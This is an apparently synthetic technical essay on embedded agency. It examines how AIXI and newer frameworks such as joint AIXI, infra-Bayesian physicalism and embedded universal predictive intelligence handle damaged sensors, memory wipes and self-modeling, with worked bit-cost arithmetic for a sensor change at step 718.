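Bensinger argues that AIXI and similar reasoners lack bridges of this kind. Alice and Everett can affect each other only by exchanging bits over a fixed link, in which a 0 that Everett sends is always a 0 that Alice receives. A real environment can affect an agent in other ways, such as dropping it into a volcano or editing its memory without sending it anything. Bensinger calls a reasoner *Cartesian*, after Descartes, if it treats itself as separate from the physical world in this way. He claims that a Cartesian Cai could not consider that some modification would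 make it smell its surroundings instead of seeing them.

If Cai wanted as many grey tiles as possible and had a bridge that linked its perceptions to its middle-left tile, it would protect that tile without being told to. It would do so for the same reason that a tiger agent that cares about the actual state protects its hearing. A Cartesian Cai would protect the tile only if its programmers had anticipated the danger.

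An anonymous specialist on AIXI answered that AIXI's hypotheses already include changes of this sort. Suppose that after step 718, an action that used to move the left arm moves the right one. To the specialist, this is just a different environment that a program can compute, and AIXI considers all such environments. The specialist applied the same reasoning to sensors. If the new observations are a computable function of the old ones, some program already prints them, and if they aren't computable, no agent could cope. The specialist argued that even the loss of all observations needs no special treatment, because it is hardly different from seeing "black" forever.

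The mathematics gives the specialist some extra support on that last point. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses a formalism in which the probabilities of the possible next symbols may add up to less than 1. The shortfall represents the possibility that the interaction ends.

So AIXI can represent a changed sensor, and we can work out with simple arithmetic how much probability it assigns to one.

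### What a change at step 718 costs

Suppose that a fault reshuffles Cai's colours at step 718. Three colours can stand for three shades in six ways, five of them different from the current one. A program that predicts the fault has to be longer than one in which nothing changes, because it must specify the step and the new assignment. Picking one step from the first 718 takes $\log_2 718 \approx 9.5$ bits, and picking one of five assignments takes about 2.3 bits.

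The 9.5 bits are a minimum for a number with no special pattern. The change isn't guaranteed to come within 718 steps, so the program needs more bits to show where the number ends. Wyeth and Hutter mention $1/[i(i+1)]$ as possible weights for an infinite list. If the reasoner weights steps this way, step 718 gets a weight of about 1 in 516,000, or 19 bits. Adding the bits for the new assignment brings the total to about 21.

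The guarantee above means that 21 bits is also the most the reasoner can lose compared with one that knew about the fault all along. It loses nearly all of this at the moment of the change, when the old program makes its first wrong prediction and is ruled out. It works out the new colours a few observations later. The agent with Dirichlet counts recovered far more slowly because it assumed that its ear would never change, whereas the universal reasoner included the change among its hypotheses from the start.

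More complicated changes take more bits to describe. If a camera with 256 brightness levels starts to show everything in negative, a short formula describes the new mapping. If it scrambles the levels arbitrarily, the description takes about 1,684 bits, and the reasoner may need a lot of data to learn it, though the loss is still bounded.

The reasoner can also learn that its sensor is unreliable. Suppose one program gives the colours a 1 in 1,000 chance of being reshuffled at every step, and stating this rule takes 10 bits. After one reshuffle at step 718, the reasoner still favours, by about 4 to 1, a program that specifies that step. After a second reshuffle at step 1,500, it favours the program with the general rule by about 70 to 1, because that program doesn't have to specify either step, and from then on it expects more faults.

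The specialist is therefore right about what happens after a change. Before the first change, however, the same numbers put the reasoner at a disadvantage. The program with a fault at step 718 and the program with no fault print the same observations for the first 717 steps, so nothing the reasoner observes in those steps can change their relative odds. As step 718 begins, the reasoner gives that fault a probability of about 1 in 2.6 million.

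Losing 21 bits once hardly matters for pure prediction, but it may be fatal for an agent that also has to act, such as a robot that has just dropped an anvil on its camera. V_V, a commenter on *Bridge Collapse*, points out that this is the familiar problem of learning in a world where some mistakes can't be undone, and doubts that it has any general solution without prior knowledge or supervision. Humans have the same problem, and small children survive it largely because other people supervise them.

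### When the reasoner can see a fault coming

People expect a hammer to break a camera, even if they have never seen it happen, because they know the camera is made of glass and metal. A universal reasoner could make the same prediction if its favoured program modelled the camera as an object.

Suppose the reasoner is choosing between two programs. Both simulate a world in which glass breaks when a hammer hits it. In the first, the reasoner sees this world from a bare point in space. In the second, it sees through a lens, which takes another 20 bits to describe, so the second program starts out about a million times less likely. When it rains, drops on the lens blur the picture, and the second program predicts the blur better, say by 3 bits per shower. After seven showers, the second program is twice as likely as the first, and after ten it is about a thousand times as likely.

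If a hammer now swings towards the camera, the reasoner expects its view to shatter. Nothing has hit the camera before, but the program needs no extra clause to make this prediction, because it follows from what the program already contains about glass. Without evidence about the lens, such as the rain or a mirror, the reasoner would still put the odds of this outcome at about a million to one against.

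Bensinger's claim that such a reasoner can't represent damage is therefore too strong when applied to sensors. The claim is easier to defend if it means that AIXI has no particular tendency to treat its camera as an object like any other. AIXI does so only when that helps it predict its observations. An agent that assumed from the start that its sensors are physical objects wouldn't have to wait for rain to learn this.

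### Changes to the reasoning itself

A cracked lens changes what goes into the reasoner but not how the reasoner works. Damage to its memory is harder to deal with. Wyeth and Hutter write that AIXI assumes its policy is fixed and that nothing in the environment can overwrite it. They repeat a common comparison to a video game player, who watches the screen and presses buttons but has no reason to think that the game is running their brain.

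Suppose a machine offers Cai a small reward for having its memory wiped. A safe next door holds a much larger reward, and Cai has learned the combination. AIXI plans as if it will always choose its actions using its full history, so by default it will expect to take the small reward and then open the safe, even though after the wipe it would have to guess the combination.

The specialist's reply partly applies to this case. To AIXI, a wiped memory could look like a broken arm. It decides to enter the right combination, and the environment turns this into a random one. A program can compute that, so AIXI can hold it as a hypothesis and refuse the offer. But the hypothesis describes the damage as a strange fact about safes and arms, and it doesn't help AIXI after the wipe. An AIXI with a changed sensor is still AIXI and can recover, but what remains after a wipe no longer has AIXI's history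 or makes AIXI's calculations, so the guarantee about bounded loss doesn't apply to it.

Upgrades raise the same difficulty. Any machine that someone might actually build could benefit from a faster processor, but to see why, it would have to connect the processor with its own thinking. The specialist correctly observes that a chip able to run AIXI would need no upgrade, since it could already compute something incomputable. But AIXI still can't fully model itself, because its hypotheses are all computable programs and AIXI is not computable.

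The obvious repair is to have the agent predict its own actions along with its observations, as parts of one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter analyse this agent, which they call *joint AIXI*, and find that it can fail to learn a very easy environment, the one that sends back whatever bit the agent has just sent, which was one of Alice's four hypotheses. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the whole run of correct observations falls towards zero. Ordinary AIXI does not have this problem. The action sequences in the proof are incomputable, as if an adversary had chosen them, and joint AIXI might never produce one by its own choices. Whether it behaves well in practice is an open question.

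Wyeth and Hutter also prove that joint AIXI does learn any deterministic environment if it rescales its probabilities at each step to add up to 1. It isn't known whether this works for environments with randomness. But rescaling removes the shortfall that represented the end of the interaction, so the agent gives no probability to its observations stopping.

### Reasoners that are part of the world

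The general problem of how an agent should reason when it is part of its environment, made of the same stuff and smaller than the whole, is called *embedded agency*. One part of this problem, *naturalized induction*, is learning a model of the world that includes oneself. In their MIRI essay, Demski and Garrabrant describe a possible structure that combines what the agent knows of itself by introspection, its hypotheses about the universe, and a bridging hypothesis that connects the two. They aren't sure this is the right structure, and say it isn't how they imagine babies learning.

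"Embedded Agency" also explains what goes wrong when the true world is not among the agent's hypotheses, as one would expect for an agent smaller than its world. The bound on prediction loss still holds, but the agent's probabilities may swing back and forth forever, and its estimates of hidden quantities may be poor. Whether the agent's lens is cracked is one such quantity, so the agent could predict its observations about as well as its best hypothesis does and still be wrong about whether the lens or the world had changed. The paper therefore includes altered sensors in the problem, but it is a research agenda and doesn't supply a method for dealing with them.

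**Infra-Bayesian physicalism** is an attempt at a method for inferring how an agent's experiences connect to the world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published it in 2021, and Kosoy explained it in episode 14 of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP. She objects that AIXI measures simplicity from its own point of view. Suppose someone throws a towel over its camera. AIXI might consider the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all of its pixels are black. If that clause takes 10 bits, the hypothesis is only about a thousand times less likely than ordinary physics. A physicist would think it absurd, because the laws of nature would have to depend on one particular camera in the universe.

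Kosoy's agent describes the universe from outside and then looks for itself in the description. Each of its hypotheses covers two things at once: how the physical world is, and what every computer program would output. The agent knows its own source code, which is a program that takes a history of observations and actions and returns the next action. The rest goes in three steps:

1. Take a possible input to that program, such as the sight of a red room.
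2. Compare two versions of the hypothesis. In one, the program responds to the red room by raising its left hand, and in the other by raising its right.
3. If the physical world differs between the two versions, the universe is running the program on that input. The hypothesis therefore predicts that the agent will see a red room.

If the two versions look the same, nothing in the world depends on what the agent would do in a red room, and the hypothesis doesn't predict that the agent will see one. If they partly overlap, the amount of overlap gives a probability. Kosoy and Appel call the mathematical operation that does this the *bridge transform*.

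This covers altered sensors naturally, because the camera is one more object in the physical description. If somebody fits a green filter over the lens, the universe starts to run the agent's program on different inputs, and the agent has no separate bridge to revise. In Cai's case, Hypothesis B would have to include something in the grid that makes northern greys register as cyan. The agent still has to find out what state its camera is in, but it can do so the same way it learns anything else about the world.

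The theory can also handle a sensor that the agent only partly understands. Suppose every second reading follows a rule the agent could learn, and the rest follow no rule it considers. Kosoy says an ordinary Bayesian agent may then fail to learn even the rule that half the readings follow. Her agents can learn it because they can hold a set of probability distributions for the other readings and plan for the worst one.

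Changes to the reasoner are harder to handle. The agent identifies itself by its source code, so if the code changes, the universe is no longer running that agent. Kosoy treats modification as a special case of being destroyed. The theory has a separate rule for false memories, because an agent that took seriously the chance that someone had just started it up with invented memories could never learn anything from its past. Under this rule, the agent is responsible only for what it does at the end of an unbroken chain of observations and of actions it would really have taken. Sleep doesn't break the chain, because the record resumes where it left off.

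In its original form, the theory also restricted what an agent could want. An agent could want more programs to run, but never want a particular program not to run, such as one that simulates a person in pain. This is because the agent always plans for the worst case and can never be certain that a program isn't running somewhere in the finer detail of the universe. Kosoy called this *monotonicity principle* the most controversial part of the framework, and a 2025 revision dropped it. Because the principle restricted only preferences, dropping it makes no obvious difference to how the agent learns about its sensors.

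Kosoy told Filan that it was unclear whether AIXI could arrive at physicalism without help. To state the hypothesis, an agent has to refer to its own source code, and AIXI's is infinitely long. An agent with access to an outside computer that could run a short version of its code might be able to state it. At the time of the interview, she and Appel had only sketched the simplest guarantees about how well their own agents would learn.

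**Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence** (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea behind joint AIXI. It defines a *universe* as an agent's policy combined with its environment. The agent has beliefs about which universe it is in, and it predicts its own actions as well as its observations. The paper uses *reflective oracles* so that the agent's hypotheses can include its true universe. These oracles are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs which can themselves consult the oracle. When a definite answer would produce a contradiction, the oracle answers at random. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge on the truth even when the future differs from the past.

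The framework is meant to explain how agents can reason about others like themselves. For example, an agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy can treat its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do, and so cooperate. The framework's hypotheses include all computable universes, and therefore every computable change to a sensor, and the arithmetic of step 718 should carry over mostly unchanged. The prior still favours universes that are short to describe, and agents still learn from a stream of observations, but the framework lacks Kosoy's procedure of searching a physical description for the place where the agent is running.

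It adds a reasoner that predicts its own actions. AIXI could represent a wiped memory only as a fact about safes and arms, whereas this agent can consider the hypothesis that it will start entering the wrong combinations after the wipe. It could learn this by watching similar agents go through the same machine, since it expects them to behave as it does. However, the convergence result applies to an agent that keeps making these predictions correctly. If the wipe destroyed the part that makes them, the agent could be unable to recover even if it had accurately foreseen the damage.
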